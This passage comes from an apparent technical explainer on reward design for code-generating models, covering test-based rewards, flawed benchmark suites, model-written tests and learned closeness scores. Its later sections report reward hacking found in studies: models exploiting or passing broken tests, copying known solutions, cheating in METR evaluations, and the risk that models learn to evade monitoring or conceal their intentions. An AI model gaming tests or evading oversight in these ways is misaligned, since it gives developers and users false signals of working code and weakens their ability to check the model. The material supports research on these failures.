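$$r(y) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if the program does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{if it stops with an error when run} \\ -0.3 & \text{if it runs but fails any test} \\ +1.0 & \text{if it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

CodeRL, which predates GRPO, subtracts a baseline's reward from each sampled program's reward. The baseline is the program the policy writes when it always picks the most probable token. If the baseline doesn't compile and the sample runs but gives wrong answers, the difference is $-0.3 - (-1.0) = +0.7$, and the update makes the sample more probable. If both run but give wrong answers, the difference is zero.

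A smaller network, the critic, reads the problem and the program and learns to predict which of the four outcomes occurred. Training scales the update at each token by the probability the critic assigns to the true outcome there. This lets one result affect some tokens more than others, since a single misplaced space can make a program invalid.

The levels help a policy that often writes invalid code, but once its programs run, the levels don't reward progress toward a correct one. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests gets −0.3, the same as one that prints 0 and stops. A correct algorithm with a missing bracket gets −1.0.

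GRPO would make this worse. If seven programs in a group don't compile and the eighth prints 0, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct program gets under a binary reward, because the formula removes the scale of the scores. The large gap between −0.3 and +1.0 matters only in groups that contain a correct program.

### Similarity to a reference solution

Training problems often come with a correct solution, and a reward can give credit for resembling it. PPOCoder, the system in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), keeps CodeRL's four levels and adds two such terms. The first is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree (a diagram of how its expressions and statements nest) that also occur in the candidate's. The second is the share of the reference's data flows, the links that show which variable each value comes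 from, that the candidate reproduces. Apart from a penalty for drifting away from the original model, the reward for a finished program $y$ with reference $y^*$ is

$$R(y) = r(y) + R_{\text{tree}}(y, y^*) + R_{\text{flow}}(y, y^*)$$

Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so a correct program gets at least 1.0 and a wrong one can get almost 1.7. Suppose the reference is the insertion sort from earlier, and a candidate copies it with the comparison reversed. If the candidate matches 90% of the subtrees and all the data flows, it gets −0.3 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.6. A correct merge sort that matches 20% of each gets 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the policy would learn to prefer the reversed insertion sort.

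Programs with similar text can behave differently, as the reversed comparison shows, and a correct solution may look nothing like the reference. For this reason, *CodeRL* rejects similarity to a reference as a reward, citing several studies that found it correlates poorly with correctness.

PPOCoder's strongest results are in producing code that compiles. When it completed unfinished Python functions, the share of results that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share that exactly matched the original text barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%. This task had no tests, so nobody measured whether the additional programs that compiled were correct. A separate experiment on translation between Java and Python removed one reward term at a time and measured only compilation. Both similarity terms improved it, and the syntax-tree term helped more.

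On APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests, PPOCoder solved 1.74% with one attempt, against 1.71% for CodeRL. Its lead was larger on MBPP, a simpler collection, where it solved 68.2% with 80 attempts, against 63.0% for CodeRL. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the MBPP difference to the learning algorithm and the drift penalty. These results don't show that rewarding resemblance to a reference program makes programs correct more often.

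### Keeping the whole list

A genetic algorithm doesn't need a single number. It only has to choose parents, and it can do so from the full list of results. The usual alternative, tournament selection, draws a few programs at random (often seven) and takes the one with the lowest total error. Lexicase selection chooses each parent as follows, as Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, describe it:

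1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the tests.
2. Take the next test and discard every program except those with the lowest error on it.
3. If one program is left, it becomes the parent. Otherwise, repeat step 2.
4. If several programs are left after the last test, pick one of them at random.

In one example, programs should compute $x_1^2 - x_2$. A generalist has errors of 7, 12 and 8.5 on three tests. A specialist has errors of 103, 1,000,000 (the penalty for crashing) and 0.01. Any method that adds up the errors ranks the generalist higher. Lexicase selection picks the specialist whenever the third test comes first, which happens one time in three. The specialist may contain code that its descendants can use.

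In one earlier run, 45 different solutions appeared in the same generation, all children of a single parent. That parent was in the worst quarter of its generation by total error, and its own parent was nearly the worst.

To check whether this result held more widely, Helmuth and colleagues took eight problems from introductory programming textbooks and removed the programs with the worst total error before each round of selection, keeping between 10% and 100% of them. On all eight problems, lexicase selection found significantly fewer solutions when fewer programs were kept. Tournament selection showed no significant relationship on any of them, since it rarely picks programs with high total error anyway. The experiment supports the explanation well, although the filter may also have removed programs that were useful for reasons other than specialization.

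Lexicase selection still requires a program to be among the best on at least one test. The prime-number program with swapped answers fails every test, so lexicase selection would discard it as soon as another program passed one.

Lexicase selection also works badly when errors are continuous, because a program that is better by 0.0001 on the first test eliminates all the others. Epsilon-lexicase selection instead keeps every program whose error is within a small distance of the best. Selection can also be slow. According to *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017), choosing $N$ parents with $T$ tests can take on the order of $TN^2$ steps, compared with $TN$ for tournament selection. For 1,000 programs and 100 tests, that is 100 million steps compared with 100,000. Selection usually takes far fewer steps than this because the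 pool shrinks quickly, and *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes that running the programs usually takes more time than selecting among them.

A method that needs less computation may achieve much the same. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, scored programs on only 10% of the training cases in each generation, changing the subset as the search went on. A specialist can then win a tournament when the subset happens to suit it. With this change, tournament selection performed about as well as epsilon-lexicase and ran much faster. But the task was to find formulas that fit numerical data, where errors are continuous, so it is unclear whether the result holds for programs that either pass or fail each test.

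### Choosing a signal by the available checker

In their survey, Masud and colleagues divide rewards into three families. Tool-based rewards include test results and coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests runs. Reference-based rewards include similarity to a known answer and how high a system ranks the right item in a list. The third family is learned evaluators.

Their main advice is to start from the strongest checker that the task offers:

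- If running tests is cheap, as in writing a function from a description, the test results should be the main reward.
- If tests exist but are slow, as in fixing a fault in a large code base, they can act as an occasional filter, while cheaper signals guide the choice among candidates. (SWE-RM, a reward model for this kind of work, mixes learned scores with execution rewards.)
- If no reliable check exists, the designer should pick the closest substitute and measure whether it tracks success. For a summary of a program in ordinary language, this is similarity to a reference text.

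The survey also advises against weighted sums in which a good secondary score can make up for failed tests, as in the sorting example. Qualities such as speed or readability should count only once the program is correct. With the binary reward $R_{\text{bin}}(y)$, a quality score $q(y)$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $\lambda$, such a gate could be

$$R(y) = R_{\text{bin}}(y)\,\big(1 + \lambda\, q(y)\big)$$

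If the quality score $q$ counts only when a program passes the tests, a wrong program gets 0 however readable it is. In GRPO, using a small $\lambda$ in the sum $R_{\text{bin}} + \lambda q$ wouldn't be enough, because when every program in a group fails, only $q$ varies, and dividing by the standard deviation scales its differences up to full size. Posterior-GRPO, one of the systems in the survey, uses this kind of gate and rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program passes the tests.

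The gate does not help with groups in which no program passes, and these remain as common as under the binary reward. In groups where every program passes, the gate provides a signal that the binary reward lacks, but the formula magnifies even trivial differences in quality between those programs.

Masud and colleagues also recommend similarity as an additional signal when test results are sparse, citing PPOCoder as an example but criticizing its fixed sum. This is hard to reconcile with a strict gate, since a signal that counts only for correct programs can't help a policy that hasn't written one yet. They base their advice on a review of many systems, not on controlled comparisons, and they found that few of the papers describing those systems report how sensitive the results are to the weights.

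### Queries, proofs and puzzles

Checkers for other structured tasks vary in strength. For a database query, an evaluator can run the candidate and a reference query on the same database and compare the tables they return. A query for customers who spent more than 100 euros and one for customers who spent at least 100 return the same table unless a customer spent exactly 100. Each database therefore works like a single test, and a small database misses many mistakes.

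A proof checker is much stricter than a set of tests. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, so an accepted proof holds for every case the statement covers. The statement can still fail to express what its writer meant. Proofs also have no natural pass ratio, because a proof with nine valid steps and one gap may be nearly finished or may rely on an approach that can't work.

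In many grid puzzles, a program has to infer a rule from examples and use it to turn one coloured grid into another. The evaluator compares the output with the right answer cell by cell, so partial credit is easy to compute and to get. For example, if the rule changes 5 cells in a grid of 100, a program that returns its input unchanged gets 95% of the cells right.

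## False passes and false failures

A test suite checks only part of the specification because it covers only some of the possible inputs. It can accept a wrong program, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false failure.

False passes come mostly from missing tests, while false failures come from tests that require something the specification doesn't. For example, if the task is to sort people by age, a test that requires people of the same age to be in alphabetical order will reject any routine that orders them differently, even though the task allows it.

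### How much twenty tests can show

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on 5% of inputs, and a tester draws 20 inputs independently and at random. The program passes all 20 tests with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes 20 random tests about 36% of the time. In a group of 16 such programs, about six would get a binary reward of 1, although none is correct. With 90 random tests, the chance that one of these programs passes falls to 1%. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes 20 random tests 98% of the time.

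Programmers usually choose test inputs that tend to expose faults, such as an empty list, repeated numbers or the largest allowed value, rather than choosing at random. If a routine crashes only on the empty list, random tests will almost never reveal the fault, but one test with an empty list will reveal it every time.

With chosen tests, a faulty program's chance of passing depends on how likely each test is to hit the fault, rather than on the share of inputs on which the program fails. If each of 20 tests independently has a 30% chance of hitting the fault, the program passes them all less than once in a thousand times ($0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$). But the tests are only as good as the tester's guesses about likely faults. Twenty tests that all try some kind of empty input are little better than one, and a fault that nobody anticipated can get past all of them. The pass ratio also no longer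 estimates reliability, because a program that fails a quarter of the edge cases may still be right on nearly every ordinary input.

### Errors in human-written suites

Early collections of programming problems had few tests. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, had an average of 9.6 tests per problem, according to the *EvalPlus Poster*. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which raised the average to 764.1 by generating new inputs with a language model and by altering existing ones. It also discarded inputs that a problem doesn't allow, since a correct program may fail on them.

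EvalPlus's additional tests for HumanEval lowered the measured success rates of 26 models. The largest drop was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. The results also showed that using too few tests can rank models incorrectly. EvalPlus also corrected errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

A reduced suite with 16.1 tests per problem was about as effective as the full one, so most of the benefit came from using the right inputs. Choosing those tests still required generating the full suite first.

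Tests from real software projects often fail correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. The tests come from the developers' own fix, so they may require details specific to it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details that the task description didn't ask for. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The other seven had various problems.

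One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.

OpenAI audited these 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks with unfair tests are more likely to end up in such a group, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, 16% of the whole set would be flawed. The true share is probably higher, but the audit can't show by how much.

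The selection also hides false passes. A model consistently passes a task whose tests accept incomplete solutions, so the audit skips that task. The results are therefore strong evidence of false failures but almost no evidence about false passes.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. When tests reject most correct solutions, passing them can be a sign that the model has seen the answer.

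OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the set's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731), while a review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

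This audit did look for false passes. The engineers judged that tests that let incomplete solutions through were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The figure from the agent review was 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they may have missed false passes in other tasks.

The best models' success rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails only 19.7% must pass some of the broken ones. Incomplete solutions and copying could each explain part of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions instead of solving the tasks.

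Unfair tests hide a model's progress and can also distort its training. Suppose eight programs all fix the diagram tool correctly, but only one happens to use the name `get_annotation`, which the tests require. Under GRPO with a binary reward, the update makes that program more probable and the other seven less probable. If none of the eight uses the name, the policy learns nothing from the group.

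### Tests written by a model

Many programming problems have no tests, but a language model can write them. AceCoder used model-written tests to label its training pairs. A model that writes tests can also serve as a reward model, scoring each candidate program by how many of the tests it passes. Running the tests is mechanical, so errors in the score come from the inputs and expected outputs that the model wrote.

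In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CodeRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes unit tests. They had a larger model write tests for problems with known solutions. They repaired some of the tests that the correct solution failed, kept only the tests it passed, and removed those that wrong programs from a weaker model also passed. Each unit test contains several cases, and a program passes only if it gets every case right.

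One way to select a program is to sample 100 candidates, write 100 tests and keep the candidate that passes the most. On HumanEval Plus, the extended version of HumanEval, this raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 53.58% to 72.01% and that of GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, from 82.96% to 86.38%. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 11.98% to 15.21%.

The published error rates need some care. The text describes the false acceptance rate as the probability that the tests accept a wrong program, but the formula in the appendix divides the wrongly accepted programs by all the accepted ones. It treats the false rejection rate in the same way, as a share of the rejected programs. The accuracy and F1 score in the same table (F1 combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that get accepted) fit only the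 formulas. They also imply that about 54% of the candidates were correct, and this gives the two error rates that a reader would expect:

| Error on HumanEval Plus | One test | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong (published) | 11.2% | 16.5% |
| Share of rejected programs that are correct (published) | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Share of wrong programs that get accepted (derived) | 7% | 18% |
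| Share of correct programs that get rejected (derived) | 50% | 21% |

A single test rejects half of the correct programs, most likely because one wrong expected output is enough to fail them. With 100 tests, a program is accepted if no other candidate passes more tests. A correct program can then fail many faulty tests and still be accepted, but a larger number of wrong programs are accepted too.

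CodeRM-8B's individual tests were worse than those of Llama3.1-70B, a model almost nine times its size, but 100 of them together were better. Ma, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's tests may be more varied, which would help because adding tests does little when they repeat the same mistakes.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how likely a program is to be correct once the tests have accepted it. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $\alpha$ the probability that the tests accept a wrong program and $\beta$ the probability that they reject a correct one. Then

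$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose 30% of the candidates are correct. With the derived rates for 100 tests, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.21$, the share becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.79}{0.3 \times 0.79 + 0.7 \times 0.18} \approx 0.65$$

The published 16.48% and 22.71% are already shares of the accepted and rejected programs, so they don't belong in this formula. Inserting them would give 67%. The error is small here only because about half of the candidates in that experiment were correct.

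If only 10% of the candidates are correct, the share of correct programs among those accepted falls to about 33%. About two out of three rewards would then go to wrong programs, even though the tests are no worse. This is one reason selection helps less on hard problems.

The real figure for hard problems is probably even lower. Some candidate always passes the most tests, so under this definition of acceptance the tests accept at least one wrong program even when no candidate is correct. The test writer may also make more mistakes on hard problems. An acceptance rate measured on HumanEval Plus may therefore not hold for a different set of problems.

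### Training the coder and the test writer together

Training CodeRM-8B required correct solutions. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement with CURE, a method that trains a single model to write both programs and tests. CURE still needs some trusted tests for each problem.

They first worked out when more tests help. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is correct, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. For each test, a correct program therefore expects $p_u$ points, and a wrong program expects $p_u p_{01} + (1-p_u)p_{00}$. The difference is

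$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)p_{00}$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the probability that the correct program gets the higher score approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. If $\mu$ is negative, more tests make the ranking worse. For instance, with $p_{01} = 0.422$ and $p_{00} = 0.147$, at least 20% of the tests must be correct for $\mu$ to be positive.

Tests can be useful even when most of them are wrong. Only 7.2% of the tests that Qwen2.5-7B-Coder wrote for a set of Codeforces problems were correct, but using 16 such tests to choose among 16 programs still raised the model's accuracy from 6.7% to 9.1%. Apparently, a wrong program's output seldom matches the wrong answer in a test.

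The theorem assumes that each test is an independent chance to catch the wrong program. But if the test writer misreads a problem in the same way as the coder, all its tests can accept the same mistake. CodeRM-8B's 100 tests still accepted about 18% of the wrong programs.

CURE turns $\mu$ into a training reward as follows:

1. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests.
2. Every program runs on every generated test and on the trusted tests. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.
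3. A generated test that accepts every correct program gets one point for each wrong program that it rejects.
4. A generated test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each wrong program that it accepts.

Suppose six of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts those six and rejects seven of the ten wrong ones gets +7. A test that rejects one correct program and accepts four wrong ones gets −4. A test that every program passes gets 0, but it would get full marks under a simpler reward based only on whether the correct programs pass.

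Wang and colleagues found that, with the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. CURE's reward clearly lowered both rates, to 9.1% for the wrong tests but only to 36.5% for the correct ones.

The share of correct tests rose much more, from 20.7% to 82.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model on Codeforces problems. The model's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 12.1% with one program, and from 12.5% to 25.9% with selection among 16 programs.

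Tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model also served as the only reward for training a 14-billion-parameter one. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. This is the most direct evidence here that model-written tests can act as a training reward. But the run was short, and a policy may need more training before it produces wrong programs that pass the tests.

### Predicting whether a test is useful

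Running every new test takes time, especially when the evaluator also has to measure how many faults the test can catch. The standard way to measure this is mutation testing, which introduces small faults into a program and counts how many of these "mutants" the tests detect. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from the text of the program and its tests whether a new test will run successfully, whether it will execute more lines of the program, and whether it will catch more mutants.

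Their best model had an average F1 of 0.69 on the validation set, up from 0.59 before fine-tuning. On a separate set of newer projects, with tests from other language models, it scored between 0.54 and 0.71, depending on the programming language and what it was predicting.

Averages can make RM-RF look more accurate than it is. For tests written by GPT-OSS-120B, it predicted that 29% would be useful, and running them showed that 30% were. But it predicted 40% for Go, where the true share was 56%, and 18% for Java, where the true share was 2%. These errors cancelled out in the average. Predictions like these may be good enough to decide which tests to run first, but they are a weak basis for rewarding individual tests.

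The model's main advantage is speed. A 22-billion-parameter version took less than three hours to process all the samples, while building and running them took several days. Bruches and colleagues did not try the model in reinforcement learning, where a test writer could learn to produce tests that only look useful.

A test is labelled correct if it runs without errors on the existing code, so a test that exposes a real fault in that code would be wrongly labelled broken.

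### How training makes false passes common

If errors were unrelated to the programs, training could tolerate many of them. A correct program would get an average reward of $1-\beta$ and a wrong one $\alpha$, a difference of $1-\alpha-\beta$. With CodeRM-8B's derived rates, the difference is 0.61, so training would still favour correct programs, though less strongly than it would without errors.

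A false pass recurs whenever the same program is run on the same tests, and the policy can learn to produce more programs of that kind. Suppose that on one problem, 20% of the policy's programs are correct, 1% are false passes and 79% fail. A binary reward gives correct programs and false passes the same score. If training removes the failures and leaves the ratio of correct programs to false passes unchanged, false passes rise from 1% to about 5% of all programs.

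Suppose that on a harder problem only 0.1% of the programs are correct and 1% are still false passes. The same training then produces a policy whose programs are false passes 91% of the time. In a group of eight samples, the first reward is also about ten times more likely to go to a false pass than to a correct program, and GRPO gives a success the most weight when it is the only one in its group.

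A habit that exploits a weakness shared by many test suites is rewarded on all of them, whereas a correct algorithm for one problem often doesn't solve the next. Reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better, can therefore spread from hard problems to ones that the policy could have solved properly. Training on learned scores creates the same incentive.

The problem is milder in selection because selection doesn't change the policy. In one of Ma, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as they sampled more candidates. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct program, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that passes more of the tests than the correct one does.

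### How often models exploit the tests

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models that could use software tools and found overall rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Several other models had low but nonzero rates. Capability alone doesn't explain the range, because the two Claude models solved 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks.

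The difficulty and wording of a task matter too. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on twenty tasks, running each model three times per task. It found patterns of reward hacking on 18 of the tasks, and more models tended to show them on harder tasks. The patterns need not be common to appear on that many tasks. Each task had 24 runs, so if one run in ten showed such a pattern, about 18 of the 20 tasks would have at least one. Some matches to these patterns were also false alarms. On one task, every model's matches were more plausibly ordinary engineering.

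*EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, and *Coding or Cheating?* likewise considers the issues users reported in earlier Claude models resolved in recent ones. But *EvilGenie* could not rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks. A fixed set of problems becomes easier as models improve, so a falling rate on it doesn't show that models hack less on tasks they find difficult.

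The largest effect on a measurement comes from a more capable model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried in June to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time. The answer depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it detected cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
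|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and it notes that the prompts and task wording can also influence the rate.

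A training run that relies only on tests rewards every such attempt as a success unless something else detects it. METR had to examine the attempts to correct for this behaviour.

### What reduces the errors

Reducing false passes usually improves the quality of rewarded programs more than reducing false failures. In the example with 30% correct candidates, halving the chance of accepting a wrong program raises the share of accepted programs that are correct from 65% to 79%. Halving the chance of rejecting a correct program raises it only to 68%. False failures matter more when they remove every reward from a problem, which unfair tests can cause.

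EvalPlus provides the best evidence on catching false passes in existing test suites. Its smaller suite suggests that about 16 well-chosen tests can catch many of the wrong programs that hundreds would catch, which matters when every training step runs thousands of programs. Removing weak tests also helped CodeRM-8B. On MBPP Plus, another set of Python problems, training improved selection over the untrained model by 3.04 percentage points with this filter and 1.69 without it.

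Human review can miss flawed tasks. Three experts checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but OpenAI still found at least 82 flawed tasks in 2026. For SWE-bench Pro, the agents agreed with the engineers on most problems but found fewer than half as many tasks with weak tests. Agents could reasonably search for unfair tests while people search for missing ones, which are harder to find.

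The results of *EvilGenie* suggest removing ambiguous problems from training or rewriting them. That would also prevent some false failures, since many of the tests in OpenAI's audits enforced requirements that the problem descriptions left out. None of these studies compared a policy trained on clear problems with one trained on ambiguous ones, so it is unknown how much this would improve training.

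The most direct remedy is to detect exploits and give them a reward of zero, but this makes the detector part of the evaluator, so the policy can learn to avoid detection instead of solving the task. METR supports OpenAI's choice not to train against the model's written reasoning for a similar reason, since such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. METR warns that if misbehaviour is detected less often in a future model, the model may have learned to evade monitoring, and that an evaluation before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

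## Learning how close a program is to a correct one

When two programs fail their tests, the results rarely show which one is easier to repair. Genetic search needs this information because it spends nearly all its time choosing among wrong programs. It can't count how many differences separate each program from a correct one, because the correct program is what it is trying to find.

Mandal and colleagues built NetSyn, a genetic search system for list programs that uses a neural network to predict how close a candidate program is to an unknown target. To train the network, they generated millions of random programs as known targets and computed how close other programs were to them. The network makes its predictions from the input-output examples and the results that the candidate produces on the same inputs, which are available even when the target is unknown. The genetic algorithm uses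 the network as a reward model to choose parents.

Earlier genetic systems often used edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the candidate's output into the right one. In the list example from the first section, the right output is [20, 10, 6, 4]. A program that reverses the list before sorting it returns [4, 6, 10, 20]. Correcting this output takes four edits, the same as correcting an empty list, even though the program contains all the right functions.

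### A language in which every program runs

NetSyn's language has two data types, integers and lists of integers. Of its 41 functions, 21 turn one list into another, for instance by sorting it, doubling every number or keeping only the positive ones. Eleven return an integer, such as the largest number or the count of odd numbers. The other nine add or remove items or combine two lists. Keeping the positive numbers and keeping the negative numbers count as separate functions.

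Programs have no variables, loops or explicit conditions. Each function takes the most recent result of the type it needs. If there is none, it uses the program's input, and if that has the wrong type, it uses 0 or an empty list. Every sequence of functions therefore runs and finishes, so crossover and mutation can't produce an invalid program.

### Three definitions of closeness

Let $\zeta$ be a candidate and $P^t$ the target. Mandal and colleagues tried three scores:

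$$f^{CF}(\zeta) = |\mathrm{elems}(\zeta) \cap \mathrm{elems}(P^t)|$$

$$f^{LCS}(\zeta) = \mathrm{len}(\mathrm{LCS}(\zeta, P^t))$$

$$f^{FP}(\zeta) = \sum_{k:\, op_k \in \zeta} p_k$$

The common-functions score, CF, counts the functions that occur in both the candidate and the target. LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest series of functions that both programs contain in the same order, possibly with others in between. The function-probability score, FP, adds up $p_k$ for the functions in the candidate, where $p_k$ is the estimated probability that the target contains function $k$. As in DeepCoder, a network estimates these probabilities from the examples.

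The original paper illustrates the scores with the target from the example above, which Mandal (2023), in *Learning-Based Automatic Synthesis of Software Code and Configuration*, prints in full, and a candidate that shares most of its functions:

- Target: Filter(>0), Map(×2), Sort, Reverse
- Candidate: Filter(>0), Map(×2), Reverse, Drop(2)

The programs have Filter(>0), Map(×2) and Reverse in common, so CF is 3, as the paper states. The paper gives 2 for LCS, but LCS as defined is also 3, because these functions occur in the same order in both programs, with Sort between two of them in the target. The longest unbroken sequence of functions that the programs share has length 2, which is also the number of positions at which the programs agree.

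Mandal's later text repeats the 2. This may be only a slip in the example, but if the training labels contained the same error, the LCS network learned a different measure of closeness from the one in the definition.

The candidate also lacks an earlier integer result, which Drop uses as the number of items to remove from the start of a list. Under the language's rules, Drop would therefore remove 0 items, not 2. This doesn't affect either score.

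CF and FP don't depend on the order of a program's functions. All 24 arrangements of the target's four functions get the maximum CF score, including the one that returns [4, 6, 10, 20]. That program's LCS score is 3 out of 4.

### Training on random pairs

To make a training example for CF or LCS, Mandal and colleagues followed four steps:

1. They generated a random program of five functions as the target and ran it on five random inputs.
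2. They generated a second program as the candidate.
3. They ran the candidate on the same inputs and recorded the result after each function. These results form its execution trace.
4. They compared the two programs and used their closeness as the label.

The example candidate's trace is [10, 3, 5, 2], [20, 6, 10, 4], [4, 10, 6, 20] and [6, 20]. The target would also produce the first two results, which can't be seen from the final output alone.

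The training set had 4.2 million target programs, with each closeness value from 0 to 5 equally common. Purely random pairs would have been nearly useless. If the target has five different functions, a random program of the same length has a probability of $(36/41)^5 \approx 0.52$ of containing none of them, and only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing all five.

Balancing the labels has a drawback, because close candidates are much rarer in a real search than in the balanced training data. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is close, and the network gives a high score to 70% of the close ones and 5% of the others. Only about 1.4% of the high-scoring candidates are close. A high score would therefore be a poor basis for accepting a program, but it is still useful for choosing parents, because close candidates are about 14 times as common among the high-scoring candidates as in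 the whole search.

The network uses LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time, to encode the input, the correct output and each result in the trace. More LSTMs combine these encodings with the names of the candidate's functions into one summary per example, and then combine the five summaries. The last layers assign a probability to each possible closeness. On validation data, when the true closeness was 4 or 5, the CF and LCS networks predicted at least 4 with a probability of 0.7 or higher. They also recognized programs that were almost entirely wrong, but had difficulty with those in between.

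### From a close program to a correct one

NetSyn's search is given the target program's length, and all 100 programs in its population have that length. In the published settings, the top five programs pass unchanged into the next generation. The learned score helps choose where to mutate a program, and the function probabilities help choose the replacement function.

If the average score of recent generations is no better than the earlier average, NetSyn searches the neighbourhood of its best programs. It replaces one function at a time with each of the other 40 and runs every resulting program on the examples. A five-function program has 200 such neighbours, and a ten-function program has 400. The learned score therefore only has to guide the search to within one function of a solution.

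With the CF score alone, NetSyn found 92 of 100 five-function programs, and 74% of runs succeeded on average. Adding neighbourhood search raised these figures to 94 programs and 77% of runs. Choosing replacements by probability instead raised them to 93 programs and 83% of runs, and using both raised them to 94 programs and 85% of runs. Most of the success therefore didn't depend on these two additions.

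### Results against other methods

The researchers generated 100 random test programs for each length from 5 to 10. Half returned an integer and half returned a list. Each method could try up to 3 million candidates per program. DeepCoder uses its predicted functions to guide a search, PCCoder extends a program step by step, and RobustFill writes one token at a time. PushGP is a genetic programming system with no learned score. The "ideal score" row gives results using the true closeness to the hidden target.

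| Method | Length 5 | Length 7 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP | 45% | 38% | 32% |
| DeepCoder | 40% | 45% | 42% |
| PCCoder | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| RobustFill | 63% | 56% | 45% |
| Output edit distance | 72% | 51% | 43% |
| NetSyn, CF | 94% | 76% | 66% |
| NetSyn, LCS | 97% | 72% | 66% |
| NetSyn, FP | 94% | 72% | 64% |
| Ideal score | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NetSyn found more programs than every other practical method at each of these lengths. With CF and LCS, it beat edit distance by 21 to 25 percentage points. The three definitions of closeness did about equally well, even though they handle order differently. Despite its known faults, edit distance beat all three neural systems on five-function programs.

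Search guided by the ideal score found every program with less than 1% of the budget, but that score almost reveals the program. It gives an exact count of matching functions, much like the exact counts of correct pegs that players use to work out the hidden code in the game Mastermind. The result shows that closeness can guide a search if it is known, but not that five examples contain enough information to estimate it.

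Programs that return an integer were harder to find. With the FP score, NetSyn never found a program containing any of four particular functions. A single number probably gives the network much less information than a list.

### Candidates and seconds

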